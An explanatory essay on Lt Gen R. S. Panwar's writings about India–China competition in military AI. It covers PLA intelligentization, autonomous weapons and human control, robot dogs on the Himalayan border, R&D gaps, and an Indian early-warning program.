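# Lt Gen R. S. Panwar on India–China competition in military artificial intelligence

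## Who is R. S. Panwar, and what are India and China competing over?

Lieutenant General (Dr) Ravindra Singh Panwar is a retired Indian Army officer. He writes about what happens when armies use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data, to help find targets, advise commanders, break into networks and steer weapons, and about what India should do in response. China matters to that question because it is the stronger military power on India's northern border and has made AI a declared aim of its armed forces. The two countries compete over territory because they have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs. They also compete, much less evenly, over the technology each would bring to a fight there.

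Panwar served in the Corps of Signals, the branch that runs the army's communications and defends its shared networks. His last post was Commandant of the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering at Mhow, in central India, where the army trains officers in cyber security and electronic warfare (jamming, intercepting and protecting radio and radar signals). *R S Panwar*, a short biography from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) in New Delhi, also lists him as the 57th Colonel Commandant of the corps, a largely ceremonial office. He holds a doctorate in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. He came to AI as an engineer and signals officer, not a China scholar, so he writes in detail about machines and institutions but only briefly about the Chinese.

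Officers like him have unusual influence on India's public discussion of military AI. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) treats publications from India's military research institutes as an important source on what the armed forces think about AI, alongside ministry reports and the doctrinal papers of the army, navy and air force. Panwar has published with two of those institutes, IDSA and the United Service Institution of India (USI).

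### What he has written

His relevant works, in order, are these:

- Essays on his website, Future Wars, from September 2017. *Network Centric Warfare*, *21st Century Warfare* and, in January 2018, *Cyberspace: The Fifth Dimension of Warfare* take up the networked forces and cyber conflict that he knew from the Signals.
- *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations: Technology, Ethics and the Indian Perspective*, an article for IDSA dated 31 January 2018. China gets one sentence of assessment: its strategists think unmanned and autonomous systems are changing the character of war, and they have labelled AI research a national priority.
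- A lecture at USI on 4 April 2018. Panwar (2018), in *Towards an Effective and Viable Information Warfare Structure*, pointed to China's drive for dominance in the information domain and suggested that Chinese advances in electronic warfare had helped to revive American interest in that field.
- The 2018 monograph for USI, subtitled *A Raging Debate and Way Forward for the Indian Armed Forces*. This is his fullest statement. It has about a page on China. The publisher's summary, USI of India's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, describes a first part on the dispute over autonomous weapons and a second on India's preparedness, its gaps and a roadmap.
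- "AI and the Rise of Autonomous Weapons", a chapter in a 2022 collection from the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank, and the journal *Global Policy*.
- "A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems", a chapter signed "Ravi Panwar" in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, which Jan Maarten Schraagen edited in 2024. Panwar sorts military AI into five levels of risk, with stricter safeguards at each step up. His concern there is with rules that any responsible state might adopt, and China's 2021 code of AI ethics is among his references.

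Panwar has also taken part in talks that included Chinese specialists. USI of India's *Mitigation of Risks in AI-Enabled Military Systems* lists him in a five-member team that steered a Track-II dialogue (talks among experts instead of governments) on military AI, with participants from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and India. Another member was John Shanahan, the retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The team presented its views at the 2023 summit on responsible military AI in The Hague. USI's account names no Chinese participant and reports no Chinese position, so it doesn't show what, if anything, Panwar learned from the Chinese side.

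Panwar wrote the fullest statement of his views in 2018, two years before Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in Ladakh and well before the current generation of AI models. His later work focuses more on risk and regulation.

### Two lines and a crisis

The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates the territory India holds from the territory China holds. India puts its length at 3,488 kilometres, from Ladakh in the west to Arunachal Pradesh in the east, while Chinese officials have put it at around 2,000. No treaty fixes the line, and the governments have never exchanged maps of most of it. Each army therefore patrols up to the limit of its own claim, and in places the claims overlap.

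The Line of Control (LoC), by contrast, divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. India and Pakistan marked it on maps after their 1971 war, and both armies know where it lies. The trouble there comes from shelling and from militants who cross the line, whereas on the LAC it comes from regular soldiers who disagree about whose ground they are standing on. When Panwar proposed "robot sentries along the borders" in January 2018, he meant them to stop infiltration by terrorists, which is far more of a problem on the LoC than on the LAC.

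In the spring of 2020 Chinese troops moved forward at several points in eastern Ladakh and blocked Indian patrols. On 15 June the two armies fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones, because agreements between them restrict firearms near the Line of Actual Control. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first deaths in a clash there since 1975. Both governments sent tens of thousands of extra troops. They then pulled back from one friction point after another, and in October 2024 they agreed on patrolling at the last two, Depsang and Demchok.

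As of mid-2026 the border is calmer, though the dispute remains unsettled. In *Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge* (2026), an interview with *The New Indian Express*, the Indian Army said that local commanders handle friction through flag meetings and talks, which have allowed patrols, grazing and religious visits. It also promised to keep a "combat-ready" posture in the north. A month later the new army chief, General Dhiraj Seth, wrote to officers telling them to prepare for a second Operation Snow Leopard, India's 2020 operation in Ladakh, and a second Operation Sindoor, its 2025 campaign against Pakistan. According to *Op Sindoor 2.0 and Op Snow Leopard 2.0* (2026), the letter was dated 6 July and told officers to check equipment, ammunition, logistics, sustainment and people.

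The "two and a half fronts" in that interview are China, Pakistan and insurgency at home. Panwar used the same phrase in January 2018, and much of his argument rested on it. He reasoned that an army that might have to fight in three places at once has a strategic interest in weapons that can spare its soldiers. He therefore presents China first as one of several threats, and then as a technological rival.

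### The PLA's three stages

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation as having three stages. The first is mechanised war, in which engines and armour determine how fast a force can move and how hard it can hit, as with a tank division.

In the second, informatized war, a side gains the advantage when its sensors, command posts and weapons share data and its opponent's do not. The Indian vice admiral Chawla (2022) writes in *China's Strategy of 'Informationised and Intelligent' Warfare* that the aim is to inflict heavy damage even on a conventionally superior enemy by attacking its command, surveillance and computer networks, including civilian ones. The PLA created the Strategic Support Force for this work at the end of 2015. According to NDU Press (2019), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, the force's main purpose was to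 combine cyber, electronic and psychological warfare for missions that Chinese leaders expect to be decisive, and efficiency was a lesser motive. Panwar singled out this force in his April 2018 lecture. *Analysing Information Support Force (ISF) of China and Its Impact on India* (Upadhyay, 2024) records that China split it into cyberspace, aerospace and information support forces on 19 April 2024.

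Intelligentized war is the third stage, in which AI shapes the sensing, the decisions and the weapons themselves. For example, a swarm of drones might search a valley, divide the targets among its members and keep working after jamming has cut off its operators, while software at headquarters drafts the commander's next options. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), broadly defines the official term "intelligentization" as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence, which would cover a logistics program as well as a swarm. That breadth makes a Chinese announcement of progress towards intelligentization hard to check.

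The word entered top-level official language in October 2017, when Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization in his report to the Communist Party's 19th National Congress. Military newspapers took it up, and NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cites a *PLA Daily* article of 26 July 2018 on how to meet the challenges of "intelligentized warfare". A year later the idea appeared in China's defence white paper. The five-year plan for 2021–25 then included a more intelligent force among its goals. IDSA's *The PLA and Intelligentised Warfare* lists two target dates alongside that goal, 2027 for an automated and computerised force and 2035 for one modern in all spheres.

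The stages overlap. The 2019 white paper acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, and since 2020 the party has told it to pursue all three stages at once. Panwar's January 2018 article appeared about three months after Xi's speech, before the vocabulary was settled, and did not use the new term. Indian writers now use it routinely. Shaw (2026), in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making*, a paper for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies in New Delhi, names the PLA's "intelligentised" modernisation along the northern frontier and hybrid threats from the west as the two pressures behind India's adoption of military AI.

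### Three classes of military AI, and a revolution

In 2018, Panwar classified military AI by use, unlike the PLA, which divides war by period. His three classes were knowledge applications, cyberspace operations and autonomous robotic systems. Roughly, software in the first class acts on a person's understanding, in the second on a computer network, and in the third on the physical world.

Knowledge applications turn data into information or advice. Examples include programs that identify vehicles in satellite images and programs that rank courses of action for a commander. A person still makes the decision, but may rely on the machine's output without examining it, a habit called automation bias that Panwar warned of in his 2024 chapter. He thought such systems might have to explain their recommendations, but acknowledged that the techniques for doing so were immature. In the meantime,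 he proposed training commanders to trust the software neither too much nor too little.

Cyberspace operations include attacking computer networks, spying through them and defending them. AI can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster. Panwar was interested in this field before he was interested in AI, and in the April 2018 lecture he argued that armies define cyberspace too narrowly. The Stuxnet malware hit an Iranian nuclear facility whose network was not connected to the internet, and he wondered whether an isolated network of combat radios might also count as cyberspace. He preferred a wider domain, "Infospace", ranked equally with land, sea, air and space. However, his 2024 risk model leaves cyber weapons for future work, so his thinking about AI is less developed for this class than for the other two.

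Panwar gives most of his attention to the last class, autonomous robotic systems. When he wrote in January 2018, Indian forces already used machines to disarm improvised bombs. He foresaw drone swarms for surveillance, the robot sentries, and armed drones for both conventional war and counter-insurgency. The most autonomous are lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which by the common definition he quoted can "select and engage targets without further human intervention". In 2024 he gave "select" a narrower meaning. A weapon that a responsible state would field does not decide for itself what counts as a target, but identifies targets that match a description supplied by a human, such as enemy tanks in a given area within a given time.

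Panwar's largest claim, which he based on these uses, was that AI and robotics would bring the next revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought. In the January 2018 article, he argued that AI had reached an inflection point after decades of disappointment. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and carmakers were promising self-driving cars by 2020. He also argued that progress did not depend on defence budgets, because commercial firms were paying for most of the research. He saw a plain military benefit in machines taking risks that would otherwise fall on soldiers, and he expected the major powers to keep developing such weapons whatever the United Nations might agree.

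That is a good argument that armies will acquire AI, but a weaker one that AI will transform war. Some of the early signs he relied on were also shaky, since the carmakers missed their date. In 2024 he complicated the argument further by pointing out that Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radars, is fully autonomous, has been in service for decades, and has no publicised features that need machine learning. So autonomy alone cannot be what is new. Learning from data is a better candidate, and in the same chapter Panwar called it the root of both the power and the risks of these systems. It lets a machine cope with things nobody could write out as rules, but also makes the machine harder to predict.

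Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, also wrote that the spread of AI and autonomous weapons will bring a new revolution in military affairs. But their study examines what Chinese writers think future war will look like, so it is better evidence that this belief is widely held than that it is correct.

The definition also includes organisational change, which new machines do not supply. Panwar had discussed this in the April 2018 lecture, which was about information warfare rather than AI. He argued that the change under way in war called for new ways of recruiting, training and promoting people even more than for new structures, and that mindsets would be the hardest thing to change. If the same is true of AI, two armies could buy similar machines and only one of them achieve a revolution.

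## How does Panwar read China's military AI and its rivalry with the United States?

In the 2018 monograph, Panwar wrote that China was "not far behind" the United States in military AI. American planners, he wrote, had made AI central to the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon launched in 2014 to regain a technological lead over China and Russia. The first two offsets, nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons in the 1970s, were meant to counter the size of the Soviet forces. He described China's civilian firms and the PLA as working together, and cited as examples the "China Brain Plan" and research that the state had commissioned from the search company Baidu.

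This page of Panwar's monograph follows *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a 2017 study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, nearly word for word. Even his sharpest claim, about the PLA and human control, matches the study. Much of the study's material on the PLA came in turn from articles by Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads Chinese military writing. Points that appear in all three sources therefore rest on the same evidence.

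### Soldiers and civilian engineers

The Baidu example is sound, but it shows only that the state was steering a private company's research, not that the results reached a PLA unit. HCSS reported that China's main economic planning agency approved an online national laboratory for deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in February 2017 and asked Baidu to set it up. The laboratory's seven research areas included image and voice recognition, which armies can use, but its declared aim was to raise China's general competence in AI. The China Brain Plan is a worse example, because most of that project is neuroscience and only one branch is brain-inspired computing.

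Better evidence has since become available. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, describes university-affiliated researchers building military language models on top of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and adapt. CSET analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, which show that the PLA is buying AI as well as writing about it.

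Early in 2017 Xi took charge of a commission to push through military-civil fusion, but a few months later Kania still saw "continued bureaucratic obstacles", as she wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). Panwar's judgement that the PLA would draw its AI from civilian engineers has nevertheless held up, though the examples he gave for it have held up less well.

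### What he added in 2022

Panwar's latest known discussion of China at any length is his chapter in Rajagopalan's collection *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022). By then he was using the PLA's own terms, "informatised" and "intelligentised" war. He wrote that many people consider AlphaGo's 2016 victory at Go to be China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a space race. He also reported the common view that China was responding to the Third Offset.

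Panwar quoted the target in China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which was to become the leading AI power by 2030 with a domestic industry worth $150 billion. The plan refers to national defence and military-civil fusion only in general terms. According to Panwar, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, funds military AI research through its science and technology arm. The Academy of Military Science and the National University of Defense Technology run projects for the individual services, and three state-owned electronics and aerospace groups do much of the development. He connected these efforts to the "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for weapons that let a weaker side strike a stronger one where it is vulnerable. His account is useful for identifying the institutions involved, but it contains no budgets, test results or numbers of machines in service, so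 readers can't judge from it how good the work is.

His view of the United States had changed more. In 2018 he described China as following an American lead. In 2022 he reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American body, had found the United States not sufficiently prepared to defend or compete against China in the AI era. The commission's March 2021 report urged the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to retire older weapons that would be of little use against an AI-enabled opponent. The commission was asking for more spending, so it had a reason to stress the gap, and Panwar relayed its conclusion without testing it.

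### What intelligentized warfare would involve

Much of the Chinese interest in machine command goes back to AlphaGo. Kania found that its match with Lee Sedol had prompted several high-level PLA workshops, where officers asked whether software that could beat a Go champion might one day outperform a general. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for AI in the command system for joint operations. PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, an attempt by the American defence research agency DARPA to predict how a battle would develop and compare a commander's options during the fighting.

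Go is a misleading model for military command. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A commander sees only part of the field, through sensors that the enemy is trying to fool, and cannot rehearse against the real opponent. The DeepSeek-based systems that the Takshashila Institution describes, which are knowledge applications in Panwar's terms, have a more limited role. They turn intercepted signals, satellite images, agents' reports and open sources into finished intelligence, recommendations and early warnings for commanders.

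Unmanned weapons are the most visible part of the programme. By 2017, according to HCSS, the PLA had tested intelligent unmanned vessels for reconnaissance and made progress with drone swarms. Chinese officials hoped that large fleets of small craft could overwhelm an American aircraft carrier's close-in defences. Wang Changqing, a designer at a state aerospace group, told *China Daily* in 2016 that future cruise missiles would let a commander steer them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them extra tasks in flight. Wang was promoting a product, and the first of these modes keeps a person in control throughout. Panwar's 2022 chapter listed two Chinese machines, the Blowfish A3 drone and the HSU001 underwater vehicle, among systems in service or close to it.

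The "cognitive domain" means the perceptions and judgement of people, from the public to military commanders. An attack there might use forged video of a surrender, or false sensor readings that lead a commander to move reserves to the wrong valley. AI makes such material cheaper to produce and easier to tailor to one person. Panwar similarly predicted in 2022 that AI would transform psychological operations, along with cyber and electronic ones.

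### Would the PLA give up human control sooner than others?

Panwar's sharpest claim about China is a short argument, which he took over from HCSS. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The PLA lets technology determine tactics. It looks at what new machines can do and then works out how to fight with them.
2. An army that thinks this way will rely on AI more readily than the American forces will.
3. AI can decide faster than people can, so waiting for a person's approval costs time in battle.
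4. The PLA may therefore be readier than others to give up meaningful human control.

HCSS bases the first step on Blasko's *'Technology Determines Tactics'* (2011), but Blasko's point was narrower. The Americans, with their advanced industry, could often write a doctrine first and then build weapons to suit it. The PLA had to fit its tactics to the weapons it had and to the people who must operate and maintain them. That habit would discourage an army from planning around machines it did not yet trust. Blasko also wrote that technology determines tactics "but not necessarily strategy", a qualification missing from Panwar's version. Older principles stand above tactics, such as People's War, the doctrine that Mao Zedong built on mass support and political commitment. Mao said of weapons in 1938 that "it is people, not things, that are decisive".

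The second step has a better defence than Panwar's. Kania thought the slogan might make the PLA more willing to experiment with AI, a weaker conclusion than his, but she put more weight on how the PLA commands. Its senior officers distrust their subordinates and keep decisions to themselves. They use modern communications to bypass several layers of command and direct individual units, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Software might appeal to them because it lets them work around subordinates they consider badly trained.

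This is plausible for software that advises a general, but much less so for a weapon that picks its own targets, because a commander who won't trust a captain with a decision has little reason to trust a drone with it. Panwar's claim depends on commanders delegating decisions to such weapons, which a centralising army might resist.

Some PLA writers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought, and keeping a person in the loop could then become a liability. But every army faces the same pressure for speed, so it doesn't set China apart. Panwar wrote in 2022 that AI would speed up the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and he still expected every major power to pursue it.

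The comparison with "others" is also doubtful, because in the same chapter Panwar explained that the United States had never accepted meaningful human control as the standard. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wants a person to control every attack. American diplomats prefer "appropriate levels of human judgement", exercised across a weapon's design and use and not only at the moment of firing. Panwar's examples of autonomous weapons included the American Phalanx gun, which finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself and has been in service since 1978. He also cited Israel's Harop, the successor to the Harpy, and a Turkish drone that may have hunted people on its own in Libya in 2020, although its maker denies that it can. He singled out no Chinese system in that discussion, and he did not repeat the 2018 claim.

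Chinese military writing gives the claim only mixed support. Chinese military writers discuss singularity, but they also write a good deal about human–machine collaboration, and the PLA's own newspaper has printed warnings about loss of human control. Those articles could be sincere or meant to reassure foreign readers, and they don't bind a commander in wartime. But if the PLA had settled on removing people from decisions, its theorists would have little reason to keep warning one another about it. Panwar wrote only that the PLA "may" be readier, and the claim remains a conjecture. Its best support is Kania's account of command culture, and the slogan Panwar based it on supports it very little.

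### What Chinese experts worry about

Chinese leaders have high hopes for military AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, former director of the military commission's science and technology work, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a driver passes a faster car on a bend. Lower-ranking specialists are less confident. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found Chinese defence experts worried about data, sensors, communications, technical standards, testing, and whether anyone could trust the finished systems.

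These problems make one another worse. A program that recognises enemy vehicles has to learn from examples, and the PLA, which last fought a major war in 1979, has few from combat. Better sensors would supply more examples, but units can't pool what they collect unless their equipment follows common standards and they share a network that survives jamming. Without realistic data, testers can't tell how the program will behave in battle, so a commander has no good reason to rely on it.

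The PLA's mass-circulation writing shows the same doubts. In some 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, authors expected AI to change particularly battlefield awareness, command decisions, unmanned weapons and operations in the cognitive domain. They also listed risks, including biased data, malfunction, unintended escalation, legal and ethical trouble, and enemy manipulation of the system. As in many armies, the leaders' speeches are more optimistic than the specialists' articles, so it would be wrong to say that the PLA as a whole overrates AI.

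The command culture that might draw the PLA towards AI could also make its AI easier to defeat. CSBA, a Washington think tank on defence strategy, argues that intelligentization aims at highly centralised decision-making, and that this centralisation makes it potentially vulnerable. If every unit depends on one picture of the battle, an opponent who corrupts that picture misleads all of them at once.

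It is unclear how far to trust what Chinese officers publish. Blasko raised this problem in 2011 over a missile designed to hit aircraft carriers, which foreign analysts were calling a game-changer. Blasko suggested that Beijing might be exaggerating the missile to frighten the US Navy into staying away. China has since put it into service. Scepticism about Chinese announcements is reasonable, but this case shows that a weapon still in development may later be deployed. Admissions of weakness deserve somewhat more trust than boasts because they do nothing to deter an enemy, though an engineer who wants a research grant also has a motive to describe a problem as serious.

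### The rivalry in December 2026

"Not far behind" is still a fair description of Chinese AI. The strongest publicly available models are American. The best open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the American leaders.

The gap between American and Chinese models may matter less to an army than whether the models are open. The PLA can install an open-weight model on a closed network, retrain it on secret material and keep using it whatever its maker or a foreign government decides. American forces don't automatically benefit from an American lead. The US government at one point declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred one of the country's leading developers from government work. US forces still have the edge in computing power, technical talent and operational experience.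 But none of this shows how well either army would fight with AI, and there is far less public evidence about that.

The United States is trying to widen the gap by restricting China's access to chips. According to HCSS, it had already stopped sales of powerful Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres in April 2015, and by 2016 China had built the world's fastest supercomputer with its own processors. HCSS took this as a sign of growing self-reliance.

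AI chips have proved harder to replace. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese laboratories have responded partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The controls could slow the next generation of Chinese models, but PLA researchers would still have the models they have already downloaded.

China and the United States have also begun to discuss limits on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

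Panwar has no known published comment on that agreement. The agreement is weak evidence against his 2018 claim. Beijing publicly accepted that one decision must stay with people, but his claim concerned fast battlefield decisions, and the agreement doesn't cover conventional weapons or the software that helps to direct them.

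## How far behind is India, and what does that mean on the border?

Panwar thought China was close behind the United States in military AI, and India a long way behind both. His evidence in the 2018 monograph came largely from national research statistics. He reported that India spent $48.1 billion on research and development in 2015, or 0.8% of GDP, while China spent about 7.7 times as much, $371 billion, or 2% of GDP. China also had 1,113 researchers per million people, about 7.1 times India's 156.

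The dollar figures must already be adjusted for purchasing power, because if $48.1 billion was 0.8% of India's GDP, then GDP was about $6 trillion, nearly three times its value at 2015 exchange rates. The adjustment reflects that a rupee buys more in India than its exchange value buys in America. That makes sense for engineers' salaries but not for advanced chips, which India imports at world prices. At market exchange rates, the same percentages come to roughly $17 billion for India and $220 billion for China, a ratio of 13 to 1.

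The gap in R&D spending as a share of GDP has since widened. India's official figure for 2020–21 was 0.64%, and China reported 2.68% for 2024. China's share was two and a half times India's in 2015 and is about four times India's on these later figures, though they are for different years. The gap in researchers per million people has narrowed slightly. Around 2020 India had about 260 and China about 1,600, roughly six times as many.

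None of these figures measures military AI. The totals include spending on cancer drugs and crop science, and they don't show whether the money produced working software. They probably exaggerate the gap in software for analyzing intelligence reports, because Indian engineers can download the same open-weight models as PLA researchers (though an Indian general might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model). They may understate the gap in robots, which have to be manufactured in the large numbers an army needs.

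Panwar's other, more direct evidence is the Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap, which India's defence ministry issued in 2018. It listed for industry what the Services expected to need over the next 15 years. None of its 221 entries contained the terms "artificial intelligence" or "robotics". A word search is a crude test, since an entry for a drone may call for software that recognises vehicles without using either term, and a secret project wouldn't be listed. Still, the PLA had by then made intelligentized warfare a public aim, and an Indian planner who thought AI urgent would hardly have left it out.

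Panwar repeated the complaint in his chapter for Rajagopalan's 2022 collection, under the heading "India: Taking baby steps". He added that the forces lacked concept papers and doctrine on how AI would affect warfare in Indian conditions. This may be the more serious failing, because an army can't sensibly order AI systems until it has worked out what it wants them for. The roadmap's 2025 edition includes AI, so the word search is now out of date.

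### Five classes of machine, applied to the LAC

In 2018 Panwar also sorted autonomous systems into five classes, from non-lethal defensive systems to ones that are "lethal, offensive and ethical". His border example was the robot sentry, which he wanted for the LoC with Pakistan. Neither the monograph nor the 2022 chapter discusses the LAC. His scheme is still useful for asking what each kind of machine would do there, but the answers below are not his.

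Machines that disarm improvised bombs are among the least harmful military robots. Such bombs are not much of a problem on the LAC, where the nearest equivalents to these machines would be robots that clear mines, carry ammunition uphill or bring wounded soldiers down.

Surveillance swarms, also unarmed, would be much more useful. The recurring danger on the LAC is that Chinese troops arrive in strength before Indian commanders react, as happened in the spring of 2020. Drones watching the approach roads could give those commanders hours or days to respond. The drones would have to fly in thin air and high wind, and the PLA would try to jam them.

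The robot sentry is poorly suited to the LAC. On the LoC, a person who crosses at night away from any checkpoint is quite likely to be an infiltrator. Panwar expects a human to supply the sentry's target description, which on the LAC would have to be something like "Chinese soldiers on the wrong side of the line", but the two governments have not agreed where the line is. A sentry that only raised an alarm would avoid this problem.

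Armed drones would have no proper use on the LAC until a war had started. The laws of war would then require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians. This would be easier in the high Himalaya than in a town, because few civilians apart from herders live near the line.

Panwar's top class is a weapon that can attack and is also "ethical", which presumably means it can obey the laws of war without a person checking it. Campaigners for a ban, whose case he set out in 2022, reply that no machine can make the value judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. On the LAC, somebody must first decide whether forty soldiers walking up a valley are a routine patrol, a provocation or the start of an invasion. That judgement is harder, and the laws of war give no guidance on it.

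By 2022 Panwar was grading systems by risk instead, using a model that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva was developing. In this model, autonomous nuclear weapons pose an unacceptable risk and nobody should build them. Swarms and fully autonomous weapons carry high risk, and defensive or semi-autonomous weapons carry medium risk. Software that supports critical decisions comes next, and its users must be able to trust it. Logistics and maintenance systems carry negligible risk.

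This grading is based on the type of machine, not where an army deploys it, which is a weakness on a disputed border. A four-legged robot carrying rations is at the bottom of the scale, but moves up two levels if soldiers mount a rifle on it. An Indian patrol that meets one at dusk may not be able to tell whether it is armed.

### Robot dogs in Tibet and Xinjiang

Chinese units have been training with both kinds. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), a study from Shiv Nadar University, collects Chinese state-media and official social-media reports from the Western Theatre Command, the part of the PLA that faces India. The command's four main ground formations are the Xinjiang and Tibet Military Regions and the 76th and 77th Group Armies. Each showed four-legged robots in at least one exercise or demonstration between September 2024 and April 2026.

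The early drills were modest. In January 2025 a Xinjiang unit used robot dogs to carry supplies past roads that saboteurs had cut in the exercise scenario. Such robots can carry 25 to 40 kilograms. That July, scouts at 5,300 metres sent a robot dog and a drone into a mock enemy barracks. The same month, a brigade of the 76th Group Army rehearsed a full attack in which armed "Robot Wolves" advanced with drones, tanks and infantry vehicles. In December 2025 a Tibet unit used robot dogs to scout, clear mines, fire weapons and deliver medical supplies in a single drill above 4,300 metres. Four months later another Tibet unit tested a robot with a loudspeaker weapon meant to drive hidden soldiers into the open.

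The evidence supports a weaker claim than Younten's conclusion that the PLA's use of these robots is "not experimental but doctrinal". At least one unit in every formation has handled the machines, and some have practised fairly complicated tasks with them at the right altitude. But the April 2026 event was a field evaluation, and a Chinese media report described the spread of Robot Wolves across several brigades of the 76th Group Army as a plan. All the primary sources are Chinese state outlets or official accounts, as Younten acknowledges, and they have an obvious motive to impress readers in Delhi.

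India deployed about 100 robot dogs to high-altitude border areas in 2024 for surveillance and carrying loads. In October of that year, the army was reportedly still exploring whether to arm them against drones. Younten judges that China's programme far exceeds India's in scale, weapons and doctrine. The difference in weapons is clear. China's programme is probably also larger, but this is unproven because the study gives no count of Chinese robots. Its best evidence of scale is that Chinese firms such as Unitree mass-produce robot dogs and that PLA units in Tibet and Xinjiang already use them.

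The robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours, and even less in the cold. Many Chinese soldiers in Tibet come from the lowlands and suffer from chronic mountain sickness, so the PLA has a strong reason to want robots there. People still have to operate and repair the robots and carry spare batteries, although Younten writes that a robot "bypasses these constraints entirely". The study cites Shanshan Mei, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, who found that many ordinary PLA units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems in the field.

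Mei's work also describes a Chinese doctrine in which unmanned systems support human decisions rather than replace them. So the robots on the plateau are poor evidence for Panwar's 2018 suggestion that the PLA might give up human control sooner than others. That could change, as the PLA has tried to buy Nvidia chips for a robot dog. Younten fears a machine that decides by itself whether the person in front of it is an enemy.

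Even a remotely controlled robot could start a crisis on the LAC if its operator misread a blurred picture or a hacker took over the controls. India and China have no publicly known agreement on robots or other unmanned systems, and their October 2024 patrolling arrangement did not cover them. The older rules on firearms grew out of encounters between soldiers, who can shout, back away or fetch an officer, while a robot dog with a rifle needs an attentive operator to do any of these.

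### A warning in Arunachal Pradesh

India's best-known claim of success with AI on the LAC comes from Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who now heads the command responsible for India's nuclear forces. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he described a software program from his time in charge of a corps in Arunachal Pradesh. According to The CSR Journal's *Indian Army Utilizes AI to Counter Chinese Action Along LAC*, the program was cheap and locally designed, and it picked up early signs of a significant Chinese manoeuvre. RNA Media reported that the manoeuvre was "unprecedented" and that India had been able to counter it.

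If the account is right, it weakens any argument that infers India's position on the border directly from research budgets. To get a useful warning, a corps commander needed data about one stretch of mountains, a few competent engineers and permission to experiment, not China's level of spending. In Panwar's terms this is a knowledge application, the class of military AI in which India's shortage of factories matters least.

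But this is one success, reported by the commander who benefited from it. Press accounts of the speech omit what data the program used, how far ahead it gave warning and how often it had been wrong before. False alarms matter a great deal because real Chinese moves are rare. If the PLA made two serious moves a year, and a program caught both but also raised a false alarm on one day in twenty, it would raise about twenty alarms a year, and only two would be right. A commander who moved troops every time would exhaust them and might provoke the Chinese, while one who had learned to ignore the alarms would miss both real moves.

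The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* reported that the army, by its own account, still needed AI to shorten decision-making, predict threats and help with deployment. One corps had a tool that its commander valued, but the army as a whole was still some way from having adopted AI.

### How much would the gap matter in a war?

Pravin Sawhney, a defence journalist and former army officer, warned in his 2022 book *The Last War* that India could lose to China within ten days. In FORCE's *China is the Threat*, he argues that Indian drones could not get through the PLA's defences on the LAC, which include cyber attack, lasers and microwave weapons that burn out electronics. He also calls the Indian Army's January 2021 display of a 75-drone swarm stage-managed, citing Lieutenant General Raj Shukla's recollection that it took 15 rehearsals.

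The Wire's *General Naravane Is Mistaken* describes how such a defeat might unfold. The PLA would take control of cyberspace, the radio spectrum and outer space, which would cut Indian communications at every level of command. Meanwhile, poisoned data and faked videos would bring civilian life to a standstill and put pressure on political leaders. Indian units might then have plenty of ammunition but not know where to send it. The PLA has long prepared for this kind of fighting. ThePrint dates the PLA's interest in information warfare to 1993, after the first Gulf War, and says it has a three-decade head start over India.

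Each of these steps is plausible, but a ten-day war needs nearly all of them to work at once, at high altitude and against an enemy who is also jamming. Ridges block radio signals, including a jammer's, and buried cable is hard to cut from a distance. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems in the first hours of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it failed to take Kyiv, which many people had expected to fall within days. The PLA may be better at this than the Russians were, but nobody has seen it attempt this in a war.

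Sawhney also judges Indian displays more harshly than Chinese ones. Armies rehearse demonstrations, so the PLA's televised drills in Tibet deserve as much suspicion as India's display of 75 drones. Shukla claimed in an endnote in Rajagopalan's collection that China led the United States in all emerging technologies, including AI and robotics. He offered no evidence, and the claim is wrong for AI models.

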